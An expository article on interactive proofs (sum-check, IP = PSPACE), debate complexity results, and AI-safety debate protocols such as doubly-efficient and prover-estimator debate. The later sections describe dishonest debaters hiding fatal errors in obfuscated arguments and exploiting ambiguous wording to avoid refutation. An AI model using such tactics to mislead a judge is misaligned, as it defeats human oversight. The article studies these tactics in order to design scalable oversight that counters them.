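The central step in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) reduces two claims to one. Suppose the prover has stated the permanents of two matrices C and D, and at least one answer is wrong. The verifier considers the line of matrices C + x(D − C), which passes through C at x = 0 and D at x = 1. Along this line, the permanent is a polynomial in x whose degree is at most the number of rows. The prover must send this polynomial, and what it sends has to match its earlier answers at x = 0 and x = 1. Since at least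 one of those answers is wrong, the polynomial it sends is wrong too, and almost certainly gives the wrong value at a random x. The verifier then has only one claim left to check, about the permanent of a single matrix, and that claim is almost certainly false.

Quantifiers pose the same problem. "For all y" combines two claims, one about y = 0 and one about y = 1, and if the verifier followed up both, the number of claims would double with every quantifier. In a debate, Bob chooses which claim to follow up. The verifier in the interactive proof instead asks about a random value, such as y = 5, where an error in either claim is very likely to show. Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *Lecture 14*, also call the verifier Bob, and find it surprising that a Bob who chooses at random has the same power as a clever one.

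The simplest version of the protocol, called *sum-check*, verifies a count. Suppose the prover claims that K combinations of truth values satisfy a formula. The prover sends a polynomial h in the first variable, where h(0) is the number of solutions with that variable set to 0 and h(1) is the number with it set to 1. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = K, draws a random number a, and asks the prover to defend h(a) in the same way, one variable at a time. The judge in the debate about primes made the same check when Alice split her count of seven into four and three. Bob then had to choose which half to dispute, but in sum-check the random number a makes that choice unnecessary.

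According to Arora and Barak, a false count passes sum-check with probability about dn/p, where n is the number of variables, d the degree of the polynomial and p the prime. For a formula with m clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or", d is at most 3m. The degree is therefore small compared with a large prime, and it stays small throughout the protocol because adding polynomials does not raise their degree.

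### Keeping the degrees low

Shamir had to deal with multiplication. The formula

∀x₁ ∀x₂ … ∀x₅₁ (x₁)

ends in fifty quantifiers for variables it never uses. Its arithmetization starts from the inside with the polynomial x₁. The last "for all" multiplies the cases x₅₁ = 0 and x₅₁ = 1, which are both x₁, and gives x₁². The one before it gives x₁⁴. When only the quantifier for x₁ remains, the polynomial is x₁ to the power 2⁵⁰.

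"There exists" has the same effect, because a + b − ab also contains a product. T and F avoided it only because they are small. The polynomial f has degree 2 in y, so combining two copies could have given degree 4, but setting z to 0 or 1 leaves just y and 1 − y. Katz notes that for n variables and m clauses, the degree can reach 2ⁿ × 3m.

The verifier could offset the extra roots by using a larger prime, because a prime far above 2⁵⁰ still has only a modest number of digits. But a polynomial of degree 2⁵⁰ can have 2⁵⁰ + 1 coefficients, more than the verifier has time to read, so even an honest prover could not communicate its proof.

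The solution is to replace every higher power of y with y. This doesn't change the polynomials' values at 0 and 1, where y², y³ and all higher powers equal y, and the truth of the formula depends only on those values. In T, 1 − y + y² becomes 1 − y + y, which equals 1. This makes sense because for either truth value of y there is a z that differs from it. The polynomial f becomes y + z − 2yz.

The replacement does change the values at other numbers. At y = 5, for instance, 1 − y + y² is 21 but its reduced form is 1. So the prover and the verifier need an extra round to get from one to the other. Katz presents this step in a version due to Shen, who simplified Shamir's proof. It works because the reduced form of a polynomial P is the straight line through its values at 0 and 1:

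(1 − y)P(0) + yP(1).

In a run on T with this extra round, the prover first sends the reduced polynomial, the constant 1. The verifier checks that 1 × 1 = 1 and draws y = 5, where the value is still 1. Next, the prover sends the original polynomial, 1 − y + y². It equals 1 at both 0 and 1, and the verifier checks that the line through these two values gives (1 − 5) × 1 + 5 × 1 = 1 at y = 5, matching the reduced polynomial. The verifier then discards the 5 and draws a new value for y, say 7. The original polynomial gives 1 − 7 + 49 = 43, so the prover must then defend the claim that "there exists z" applied to f(7, z) gives 43.

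A prover that enters this extra round with a false claim must send a false polynomial, as in the other rounds, and the new random value of y exposes it with high probability.

The full protocol includes such a round for every free variable after each quantifier. A formula with 50 variables therefore takes 50 rounds for the quantifiers and 1,275 for the reductions. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the polynomials have degree at most 2, except in the last n reductions, where the formula's own polynomial can have degree 3m. Katz adds up the risks from all the rounds to show that a false claim survives with probability at most (3mn + n²)/q, where q is the prime. With 50 variables, 200 clauses and a 100-bit prime, this is less than 1 in 10²⁵. The prover sends about 34,000 numbers in total, whereas checking the formula directly could require trying 2⁵⁰ combinations of values.

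The number of rounds grows with the size of the formula, as the number of statements does in the debate theorem. Lund and colleagues point out that if a fixed number of rounds were enough even for their permanent protocol, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to a finite level.

Shamir's original proof lowers the degree by rewriting the formula. After each "for all", it introduces a copy x′ of every earlier variable x, adds the condition that x′ equals x, and uses only x′ from then on. As a result, no variable has more than one "for all" between its quantifier and the places where it appears. Mittmann's *IP = PSPACE* (2006) shows that this keeps the degree to at most 2n for a rewritten formula of length n. The rewriting makes the formula longer, and the number of new variables grows like the square of the original length.

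For this to work, "there exists" must not raise the degree, so Shamir replaces it with the sum P(0) + P(1). A true formula can then have any positive value. Mittmann gives an example with k variables whose value is 2 to the power 2ᵏ⁻¹, which is too long to write down. The prover therefore claims only that the value is not zero modulo a prime it chooses, and Mittmann proves that a suitable prime of manageable size always exists. The rule a + b − ab avoids this problem because it gives every formula without free variables the value 0 or 1.

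The two methods are more similar than they look. Shamir's rules turn the statement "there exists x′ such that x′ equals x and P(x′) holds" into (1 − x)P(0) + xP(1), which is the straight line from Shen's version. Arora and Barak therefore treat them as two descriptions of the same protocol.

### Where the proof uses coins and algebra

The verifier uses its coins only to choose the number it substitutes for a variable, and it must do this after the prover has sent a polynomial. If the prover in the run on F had known that the verifier would draw z = 4, it could have sent 1 + 26z − z². This polynomial passes the check because its value at z = 0 is 1, and at z = 4 it gives the correct value, 89. The prover could then have answered every later question truthfully, and the verifier would have accepted a false claim.

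Shamir's verifier can announce its random draw openly once the prover has sent its polynomial, whereas Marla must not see which cup holds the Coke before she answers. *IP=PSPACE (interactive proof=polynomial space)* (1990), the conference version of Shamir's paper, already mentions these public coins and that an honest prover succeeds with probability one.

The algebra makes a check at a random number likely to expose a false polynomial. Arithmetization extends the formula to numbers other than 0 and 1, the limit on a polynomial's roots ensures that a false polynomial is wrong at nearly all of them, and degree reduction keeps the messages short enough for the verifier to read. At the end, the verifier must calculate a value such as f(5, 3) itself, which it can do only because it has the formula written out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient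 Debate* that the theorem fails when the computation depends on judgements from a black box.

### Soundness against any prover

Nobody contradicts the prover, and the verifier's guarantee holds whatever the prover's goals or skill. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, however much computing power the prover has. Arora and Barak let the prover choose its answers using any function, even one that no computer can calculate, and a false claim still fails with high probability. Tossing coins doesn't help the prover, because some fixed way of answering does at least as well as the average over its coin tosses.

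Bob's mistakes can let a false claim win a debate, but a mistake by the prover can only make the verifier reject. The verifier accepts a false claim only when its random draws are unlucky, and it controls how rarely that happens.

Computer scientists have used this guarantee to check programs that may contain bugs. Lund and colleagues treat a program that supposedly computes permanents as the prover. The checker runs it on one matrix, then tests the answer by running it on the other matrices that come up in the protocol. If the first answer is wrong, the checker will almost certainly detect the error, even if the program is full of bugs or was written to deceive. The check shows that the answer for this matrix can be trusted, but not that the program is right about every matrix. Babai notes that Shamir's protocol extends the method to programs for PSPACE-complete problems.

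For true claims, however, the verifier depends on the prover. If the prover sends a wrong coefficient in the run on T, the verifier will probably reject, even though T is true. A rejection therefore shows only that this prover failed to prove the claim, which may still be true.

To get a "no" it can trust, the verifier asks for a proof of the opposite claim. The opposite of F is "for all z there exists y with y equal to z". This is also a quantified Boolean formula, and it is true, so an honest prover can prove it by the same protocol if it has enough computing power. At each step the prover must calculate a polynomial that depends on exponentially many combinations of values. Arora and Barak note that polynomial memory is enough for these calculations, but nobody knows how to do them in polynomial time.

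## Protocols that mix opponents, coins and algebra

The debate theorem relies on an opponent, and the proof of IP = PSPACE relies on coins and algebra. Some other protocols replace the opponent with a random player but use no algebra, while others have two opponents and a judge who tosses coins. Comparing these protocols makes it easier to tell what opponents, coins and algebra each contribute.

### A coin in place of the opponent

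Suppose Alice debates a quantified formula against a coin. She chooses the "there exists" variables as before, but a fair coin toss sets each "for all" variable when its turn comes. Christos Papadimitriou studied such *games against nature* in 1985 and asked whether Alice can win with probability at least 1/2. He proved that the problems that can be expressed this way are exactly those in PSPACE. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, takes this to mean that playing against nature is as hard for Alice as playing against an evenly matched opponent.

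However, the coin cannot simply replace Bob. In F, Alice picks z, then the coin picks y, and the two differ half the time, so she wins with probability 1/2 even though F is false. In T, she sees y first and always wins.

The same thing happens with longer formulas. If the formula is true, Alice has a strategy that wins whatever the coin does. If it is false, then for every strategy she might use, at least one sequence of tosses makes her lose, the one Bob would have chosen. With m tosses, her chance of winning is therefore at most 1 − 2⁻ᵐ. To lower the threshold from 1 to 1/2, we can toss one extra coin at the end and have Alice lose if it lands tails. Her best chance is now exactly 1/2 if the formula is true and less than 1/2 if it is false. This shows, without any algebra, that anyone who could answer Papadimitriou's question could decide every quantified Boolean formula.

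But the difference between "exactly 1/2" and "less than 1/2" can be tiny. In a longer version of F, Alice writes down 50 bits, Bob then writes down 50 bits, and Alice wins unless the two strings are identical. Bob can always win by copying her string. Fifty coin tosses would match it with a probability of only 1 in 2⁵⁰, so Alice would almost certainly win all of a thousand games against the coin. She would lose about once in a million billion games. Her exact chance of winning gives the right answer, but nobody could watch enough games to estimate it that precisely.

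An interactive proof has to work in a single conversation, so it needs a wide margin between true and false claims, which algebra provides. Feigenbaum restates the result of Lund and colleagues and Shamir as a way to translate any PSPACE question into a game against nature. Alice can win the translated game with certainty if the answer is yes, but her chance of winning is below 2 to the power −nᵉ if the answer is no. Here n is the number of variables in the translated game, and e can be any constant below 1. With 10,000 variables and e = 1/2, her chance is less than 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

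F shows the improvement on a small scale. Alice's false claim succeeds half the time against a plain coin, but at most 4% of the time against the verifier who substitutes random numbers modulo 101. Both opponents are equally random, so the improvement comes only from arithmetization.

### A judge who reads a few bits

In all of these games, the judge reads everything the players write. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) asked how a voter could pick the winner of a debate after hearing only a few random sound bites. They proved that every problem in PSPACE has a debate format in which the judge reads a constant number of bits of the debate, however long the input is. To choose those bits, the judge tosses O(log n) coins, at most a constant multiple of log n, where n is the length of the input.

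This judge always names Alice the winner if she is right and plays optimally. If she is wrong and Bob plays optimally, the judge names her at most half the time, and repeating the check makes this error rarer. Condon and colleagues also use a second debate, on the opposite claim, to get a judge who never names the wrong winner under optimal play but sometimes reaches no verdict.

The coins are essential here. If a judge without coins always reads the same ten bits, nothing else in the debate can affect the verdict. The judge could try all 1,024 combinations of those bits and work out alone who would win, so such debates only reach P.

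The proof has two halves, and only the second uses algebra. The first half shows that the judge needs to read only a few complete statements. In an ordinary debate, a few random statements don't help much, because the values of two variables out of fifty rarely settle anything. Condon and colleagues therefore make the debate much longer than the list of variables and have the debater write down a whole tree in every round. The tree records each line of play the other side has put forward and the debater's reply to it. Honest debaters never change a reply, so each new tree only adds to the previous one.

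At the end, the judge reads the last tree from each side. If both are in the proper form, they have exactly one line of play in common. If this line gives every variable a value, the judge checks the formula to decide the winner. A debater with a false claim would lose this check, and can avoid it only by stalling or changing earlier replies. To catch this, the judge picks one of Alice's earlier rounds at random and compares it, and Bob's statement just before it, with the final trees. If Alice's claim is false and the common line is still incomplete, at most n − 1 of her rounds can pass this test, where n is the number of variables, because each round that passes must have made the common line longer. With 50 variables and 983 rounds, the judge chooses among 490 of Alice's statements, of which at most 49 pass, so the judge accepts her false claim at most 10% of the time.

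These statements are long, and the second half of the proof replaces them with a few bits. A judge who read ten bits of an ordinary statement would probably miss a lie that changed only one bit. The debaters must therefore write in an error-correcting code, in which any two different statements differ in a large fraction of places. One part of Condon and colleagues' code replaces a string with the parities of every selection of its bits. It turns 01 into 0101 and 11 into 0110, which differ in two of four places. The other part uses low-degree polynomials, much as the interactive proof does.

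After the debate, Alice adds a proof that the original judge would have ruled in her favor. She writes it in a format from the PCP theorem of 1992, which showed that a verifier can check a suitably written certificate for any NP problem by flipping O(log n) coins and reading a constant number of bits. Bob could try to sabotage this proof by writing gibberish instead of properly encoded statements. If he does, Alice may prove that his statement was gibberish.

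All this makes the debate longer. In *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, Drucker notes that repeating earlier moves in each round alone roughly squares the length. He avoids this with codes designed for two-way conversations over a noisy line. If a circuit with s gates can judge the original debate, his version has length s times a power of log s.

*Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions*, a follow-up by Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, replaces Bob with a coin in this setting too. The judge still needs only a constant number of bits, some from Alice and some from the coin. The paper applies the result to games of chance such as solitaire Mah-Jongg, in which a player removes matching pairs of tiles while other tiles are still hidden. With arbitrarily many tiles, even roughly estimating the best possible chance of winning is PSPACE-hard.

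This gives several combinations in which both players see every move:

| Second player | Judge's own coins | What the judge reads | Problems covered | Algebra in the proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | None | Everything | PSPACE | No |
| Coin, dividing line at 1/2 | None | Everything | PSPACE | No |
| Coin, wide margin | None | Everything | PSPACE | Yes |
| Opponent | O(log n) | A constant number of statements | PSPACE | No |
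| Opponent | O(log n) | A constant number of bits | PSPACE | Yes |
| Coin | O(log n) | A constant number of bits | PSPACE | Yes |
| Opponent | None | A constant number of bits | P | No |

The protocols use algebra when a few random choices must expose a lie that could otherwise be confined to one place. The protocol in the fourth row is an exception because the debaters' repeated trees spread a lie over most of the rounds.

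### Hidden moves and shorter games

The PSPACE results in the table assume that nobody hides a move. If Alice cannot see y in T, she has to guess, and T becomes as hard for her as F. *The Complexity of Debate Checking*, by Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz, examines debates of this kind, with polynomial-time judges and debaters who do not randomize. If Alice sees none of Bob's statements, she loses nothing by making all of hers before he begins. With a judge who tosses no coins, such debates reach only the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. If Bob can hide some statements and show others, the class is PSPACE again.

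Hidden information can also make the class larger. In a *refereed game*, a verifier that tosses coins sends private questions to two competing provers, and neither prover sees the other's questions or answers. The provers may randomize too, which helps when moves are hidden. In T with y hidden, for example, Alice can guarantee a 50% chance of winning by tossing a coin to choose z.

Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian worked out the power of these games in "Making Games Short" (1997). *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014) summarizes their results: refereed games with one round cover exactly PSPACE, and those with polynomially many rounds cover exactly EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time. In an open debate, by contrast, one statement from each side reaches only the second level of the hierarchy.

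According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, Feige and Kilian's proof for EXP uses the same arithmetization technique as the proof of IP = PSPACE. With one prover, each random number needs its own round, because the prover must send its polynomial before it learns the number. A second prover shortens the game by letting the verifier ask everything at once while hiding from each prover the points at which it will test that prover's answers.

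Kol and Raz use this idea in a protocol that finds the output of a circuit. One prover receives a set of curves and must send polynomials that describe the correct values along them. The other receives points and lines that meet these curves, and sends polynomials for the lines. Each prover's questions contain the points at which the verifier will test the other prover's polynomials. The verifier starts from a value that it can calculate from the circuit's input and works back to the output, using each polynomial that passes to test the next one. A false polynomial will almost certainly be wrong at the test point, which is hidden from the prover who sent it. The protocol assumes that at least one prover is honest, so the verifier can tell who is lying from the first polynomial that fails.

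Their protocol can also use shorter messages if it runs for more rounds. For a circuit of size s and depth d (the number of gates on the longest path from input to output), r rounds require messages whose length is proportional to the r-th root of d, apart from a factor that depends on log s. If the depth is 10,000, that root is 10,000 for one round, 100 for two and 10 for four. The single-prover protocol that Kol and Raz build on needs a number of rounds that grows with d itself, but its verifier can catch any liar. The verifier in Kol and Raz's protocol will accept a wrong answer if both provers give the same one.

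The complexity class also depends on what the players can remember. Feigenbaum reports that if the prover arguing for "yes" cannot remember its earlier moves but its opponent can, the class becomes NEXP, the problems whose "yes" answers have certificates of up to exponential length. A forgetful prover is like a series of copies that cannot see one another's answers, which some later debate protocols use on purpose. If the "no" side forgets instead, the class consists of the problems whose "no" answers have such certificates. Feigenbaum concludes that no kind of game with hidden information matches a complexity class as reliably as open games of polynomial length match PSPACE.

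### One faulty gate

In the debates with sound bites, the judge tosses coins to decide where to look. Bob can choose instead. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the *debate query complexity* of a problem as the smallest number of bits, counting both the input and the debate, that a judge without coins must read to name the right winner under optimal play. If a circuit with s gates solves the problem, log₂(s) + 3 bits are enough. This gives the 23 bits for a million gates in the earlier example, and 43 bits for a trillion gates.

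F shows why it is enough to check one gate. The judge's test of whether y and z differ can be a circuit with four gates:

- a = y or z
- b = y and z
- c = not b
- d = a and c

Alice picks z = 0 and Bob picks y = 0, so the correct values are a = 0, b = 0, c = 1 and d = 0. Alice writes down the values of all four gates, and to win she needs d = 1. If she changes only d, Bob names d, because "0 and 1" is 0. If she also changes a to 1, so that d follows from its inputs, Bob names a, because "0 or 0" is 0. She can move the error to another gate but cannot remove it, because d would be 0 if every gate followed from its inputs. When Alice's claim is true, she can write down the correct values, and Bob has no faulty gate to name.

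For such a small circuit, the method makes the judge read more than necessary. The judge reads two bits to learn which gate Bob means and up to three more to check it, while reading y and z directly would take two. The method helps when the judge's computation is large. For a problem in PSPACE, the debaters first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out the judge's whole computation on that debate's transcript, and Bob names one faulty gate. A polynomial-time judge corresponds to a circuit of polynomial size, so if the circuit has n⁵ gates, for example, the new judge reads 5 log n + 3 bits.

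Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that debates in which the judge reads O(log n) bits can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. These are the problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and an *advice string* of polynomial length, which may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself. Advice is needed because their definition allows a different judge for each input length and doesn't require that a program be able to construct these judges. Each bit the judge reads at most doubles the number of places it might look next, so a judge who reads O(log n) bits can reach only polynomially many places. A table of polynomial size can therefore describe everything the judge might do, and this table serves as the advice. Because advice can contain facts that no program can compute, PSPACE/poly also includes some problems outside PSPACE.

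Many problems require nearly this many queries. If the answer can depend on any of the n input bits, the judge needs at least log n queries. With fewer, there would be some input bit that it never reads, whatever the debaters write. Changing that bit would not change the winner, even when it changes the right answer. To decide whether a string of a million bits contains an odd number of 1s, the judge therefore needs at least 20 queries. A circuit of about a million two-input gates can answer the question, so 23 queries are enough.

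It will be hard to prove a much higher minimum number of queries for other problems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if some NP problem needed log n + 6 queries, every circuit for it would have at least 8n gates. The best lower bound they could cite for such a problem was about 5n gates.

### Why the two counts do not conflict

Coins would only slightly reduce the number of queries the judge needs. If two inputs differ only in bit i and have opposite answers, Alice can play as she would on the input where she is right, and Bob can play as he would on the one where he is right. The transcript could then have come from an honest debater on either input, so the judge must read bit i to tell the inputs apart. Tossing coins does not reveal which bit that is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that a judge with coins who is wrong at most a third of the time still needs at least log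 n − 3 queries. For a million bits, the minimum is 17 with coins and 20 without. They also prove that if a judge with coins can decide with q queries, one without coins needs fewer than q + log N + 10, where N is the combined length of the input and the debate.

This is consistent with the 1995 result, in which a judge with coins reads only a constant number of bits, because Condon and colleagues count only the bits read from the debate. Their judge can also read the whole input, so it always knows bit i, and the argument for a minimum of log n − 3 does not apply. To find out whether a million bits contain an odd number of 1s, it can count them without reading any of the debate. By the 2026 count, the same question takes at least 17 queries, even with coins. The later count is more relevant when the input is too long for the judge to read.

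The two protocols also find errors differently. Condon and colleagues' judge tosses O(log n) coins to choose where to look. This choice doesn't depend on where the error is, so the code has to spread the error over much of the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' judge reads O(log n) bits from Bob, who knows exactly where the error is, so Alice can write out her computation without any code or algebra.

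The low number of queries is encouraging for a judge with little time. But Alice can write out the judge's computation only if she knows its circuit, and nobody has a circuit for a human judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list opaque judges, such as large language models, as an open problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) instead treats human judgement as a black box that answers questions, and counts how many questions the protocol asks.

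## Debate between bounded debaters: what remains of the PSPACE claim

In the 2018 theorem, Bob has unlimited computing power, so he can always find the flaw in a false argument. A trained AI system cannot always find it, even when it has good evidence that the argument's conclusion is false.

### Obfuscated arguments

Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. She argues that no number from 2 to 89 divides it, which would be enough because 90² is more than 8,051. Bob repeatedly chooses which half of the range to dispute, until one number is left for the judge to test. He chooses the halves that contain 83 and wins, since 83 × 97 = 8,051.

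Now suppose the number has 600 digits and is the product of two random primes of about 300 digits each. Bob can still tell that it is composite, because the Miller–Rabin test detects this in polynomial time without producing a factor. But to choose the right half he has to know where the smaller factor lies, and no known polynomial-time algorithm can find it. If he guesses, he has to be right about a thousand times in a row. Alice doesn't know the factor either, but she only has to keep claiming that each range contains no divisor.

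Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, which they called an *obfuscated argument*. They had no fix, and thought the problem might limit amplification as well as debate.

Changing the judge's rule would not solve this problem. If Alice wins whenever Bob fails to point out a flaw, she wins with her false claim. If Bob can win just by insisting that there is a flaw somewhere, he can also defeat true claims.

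None of this contradicts the 2018 theorem, since a Bob with unlimited computation would factor the number. But the theorem doesn't account for how much computation each debater needs. In this example, Alice can lie in polynomial time, while Bob may need exponential time to refute her.

### Doubly-efficient debate

In their 2023 paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the debater defending the right answer to have a strategy that runs in polynomial time and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They also require the judge to do much less work than the debaters, which is why they call the model *doubly-efficient debate*.

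They represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers a yes/no question in one step. The debaters may consult it too, but in practice they predict a person's answer from what they learned in training, so only the judge's questions take up human time.

Suppose a program takes T steps, uses S bits of memory and consults the oracle along the way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a debate can settle what the program outputs with these costs, up to constant factors:

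- the honest debater needs T log T time
- the judge needs S log T time
- the judge asks the oracle a constant number of questions.

The protocol is the midpoint game from the PSPACE proof, with a new analysis of how much computation each party does. Alice runs the program once and keeps a record. Bob reruns the disputed stretch in every round, but the stretch halves each time, so his reruns take only O(T) steps in total. The judge checks about log T configurations and one step of the program.

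The PSPACE claim covers programs that use little memory but run for a very long time, such as 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The judge's work stays small for such a program, but the honest debater has to carry out all 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The bounds still hold, but the debate is doubly efficient only if the program's running time T is polynomial.

For comparison, the best single-prover protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues could cite, by Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, needs a verifier that works for about S² steps, times a power of log T. For a program with a million bits of memory that runs for 2⁴⁰ steps, or about a trillion, S log T is 40 million and S² alone is a trillion, leaving out constants. That verifier would therefore do at least about as much work as running the program. In 2023 it was still open whether S² could be reduced to S.

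To get this saving, the judge has to rely on one of the two debaters playing the honest strategy. The single-prover protocol, however, uses the PCP theorem and fails when the program queries a black box.

### Questioning copies of a debater

A second version of the protocol uses *cross-examination*, which began as a way to counter vague language. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in 2019 in which people debated physics puzzles. One puzzle was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The dishonest debater often avoided refutation by using an ambiguous phrase and deciding later what it had meant.

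The researchers therefore let each debater question copies of the other as it was when it made the original statement. The copies cannot communicate, and each has to explain the phrase without knowing which meaning will be convenient later. If the copies agree, the dishonest debater has committed to a meaning that the honest debater can attack. If they disagree, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

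Barnes and colleagues also report that cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, where certificates can be exponentially long. Suppose a formula has 2¹⁰⁰ variables, all bound by "there exists", and a short program lists its clauses. Alice cannot write down a value for every variable, but Bob can name a single clause with three variables, and the judge can ask three copies of Alice for one value each. No copy knows which clause is in dispute, so the copies can only answer from a list of values Alice fixed in advance. If no list satisfies the whole formula, Bob can always name a clause that fails.

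This needs no algebra, but it takes debate even further from what real systems can do, because Alice has to find a suitable list of 2¹⁰⁰ values and Bob has to find the one clause that may be wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use cross-examination for a more modest purpose. A language model is easy to copy, because one can run it again without the earlier messages. Their definition also lets the judge read only selected parts of the debate. Alice writes out the program's whole run, Bob names one faulty step, and the judge checks that step, much as in the protocol with one faulty gate. The honest debater's time is still T log T, but the judge's time no longer depends on the program's memory and is proportional to l log T, where l is the length of a question to the oracle.

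### Claims with a witness

In an example from the 2023 paper, a researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher plans to search the literature, leave out studies with clear methodological flaws and analyse the rest statistically. This plan corresponds to the program, and it queries the oracle whenever someone has to decide whether a flaw is clear. Alice carries out the plan and records every decision. If Bob objects to a decision, people look at only that one.

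The researcher might also leave the plan to Alice, who then has to supply both a plan and a justification for it. Together these form a *witness*, another word for a certificate. The program now checks the justification and carries out the plan, and the debate proceeds as before, using about the same resources.

The theorem assumes Alice has the witness and does not count the effort of finding it. Without a witness, she cannot prove even a true claim. Bob doesn't need a witness, since he can run the check on whatever Alice offers and point to the step that fails.

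This version covers the problems in NP, with human judgement available to the program. In the 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues assigned NP to a judge who hears one statement and no reply. Bob therefore does not enlarge the class, but he reduces the judge's work from checking every step of Alice's argument to checking one.

### Noisy human judgement

So far the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, but people disagree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also consider an oracle that answers yes with some probability, such as 3/4 if three out of four raters would call a study flawed. The program's output is then random too, and Alice claims that it answers yes with probability at least 2/3.

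The debate follows the program step by step. At a step that consults the oracle, it might go like this:

1. Alice states the probability of a yes, say 0.75.
2. Alice asks a fresh copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a fresh copy of Alice for another. Suppose they get 0.62 and 0.71.
3. They add the numbers and drop the whole part, which leaves 0.33. Because 0.33 is below 0.75, Alice records a yes.
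4. If Bob thinks that 0.75 is wrong, he can stop the debate. The judge then puts this one question to the oracle many times and compares the share of yes answers with Alice's figure.

If Bob never stops the debate, the judge accepts whatever output Alice recorded at the last step.

Neither debater can rig the draw in step 3, because the sum of the two numbers is random as long as one of them is random and independent of the other. This deals with a problem from the 2018 paper, where Alice could choose the noise in a simulation to favor her answer.

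Small errors are harder to handle because they can add up. Suppose a program asks 1,000 questions and outputs yes only if every answer is yes. The output is certain to be yes if every answer is, but it is yes only 37% of the time if each answer has a 99.9% chance of being yes. Alice could therefore change the result by shifting every probability by a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little for Bob to prove at any single step.

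The theorem therefore requires the program to be *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that if the probabilities of the oracle's answers shift by some amount, the program's chance of outputting yes must shift by less than K times that amount. K must be at least 632 in the example above, but it is 1 for a program that makes a single query and outputs the answer. The number of questions the judge asks grows as K², so the protocol saves human effort only if K is well below √T.

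A constant number of questions can still be large. For K = 1, the protocol's formula gives about 20 million human ratings of the disputed step, whether the program has a thousand steps or a trillion. A version of the proof checked by computer in the Lean proof language uses different constants. These figures matter less than how the number of ratings grows, but they show that the protocol is not ready to use.

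If Alice's claim is true and she plays honestly, she wins with probability at least 3/5. If the program outputs yes with probability below 1/3 and Bob plays honestly, Alice wins with probability at most 2/5. A single debate's verdict is therefore not very reliable, but the majority verdict of 101 independent debates is wrong about 2% of the time.

These coins serve a different purpose from the ones in the proof of IP = PSPACE, where the verifier draws a random number to test whether a claimed polynomial is false. In this protocol, the debaters draw a random number to imitate a person whose answer varies, and the judge samples the oracle to estimate a probability. When the oracle always answers a given question the same way, the protocol needs no coins and the honest debater always wins.

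### When the full argument is too long

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by making Alice write out every step in a form a person could judge. If her result is false, at least one step is wrong, and Bob can find it by running the program himself. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the 2023 paper, warns that this written version might be as long as an AI system's training data, even if the system itself can reach the answer in a few steps with shortcuts it learned in training.

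Expanding only the disputed steps makes an argument much shorter, but it brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and each takes another 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The full version has a million steps, but if Bob disputes one step and Alice expands only that one, she writes about 2,000. However, Alice can fill her first 1,000 steps with claims that neither debater knows how to check, and then Bob can't tell which one to dispute.

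The post suggests letting Bob test Alice with a problem whose answer he already knows. In the factoring example, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice which range contains a factor. This would let him expose her if she is only pretending she can solve such problems. The test doesn't work for some problems, such as proof-of-work puzzles, which ask for an input that makes a cryptographic hash function produce a special kind of output. Making up a solved example of such a puzzle is just as hard as solving one. In reply to a comment on the post, one of the researchers wrote that they did not know how to make this protocol work, but had a different one with better properties.

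### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. The protocol first appeared in 2025, but its main theorem contained an error. Three researchers found and corrected the error and later became co-authors. The revised version dates from July 2026.

Alice, the *prover*, splits her claim into a few subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, estimates the probability of each combination of true and false subclaims, which also gives a probability for each subclaim. Alice then chooses a subclaim to examine next and bets that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and the verdict counts as 1 for true and 0 for false. If Alice bet in the right direction, she wins the difference between Bob's probability and the verdict.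 Otherwise, she loses that amount.

Suppose Alice again claims that a large composite number is prime and divides the possible divisors into ten ranges. Bob says that exactly one range contains a factor and that each is equally likely, so he gives "no factor here" a probability of 90% for every range. If a person could judge a range immediately and Alice bet that 90% was too low, she would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the tenth time. Neither this bet nor the opposite one would gain her anything on average. Bob has maintained that the number is composite without knowing where the factor is.

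Earlier rounds have no human verdict, so Alice instead bets on whether Bob's probability for a claim is too high or too low compared with what his probabilities for its subclaims imply. This keeps his estimates consistent from round to round. She also earns a small reward at the start if her answer matches one drawn at random from Bob's opening estimate, so if Bob estimates well, she does best by giving the right answer.

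But a dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against a true claim. If Alice's argument depends on all ten of its subclaims, he can say that one is false without saying which. He then assigns each subclaim a probability of 90%, which is only ten percentage points too low, but assigns the whole claim 0% instead of 100%.

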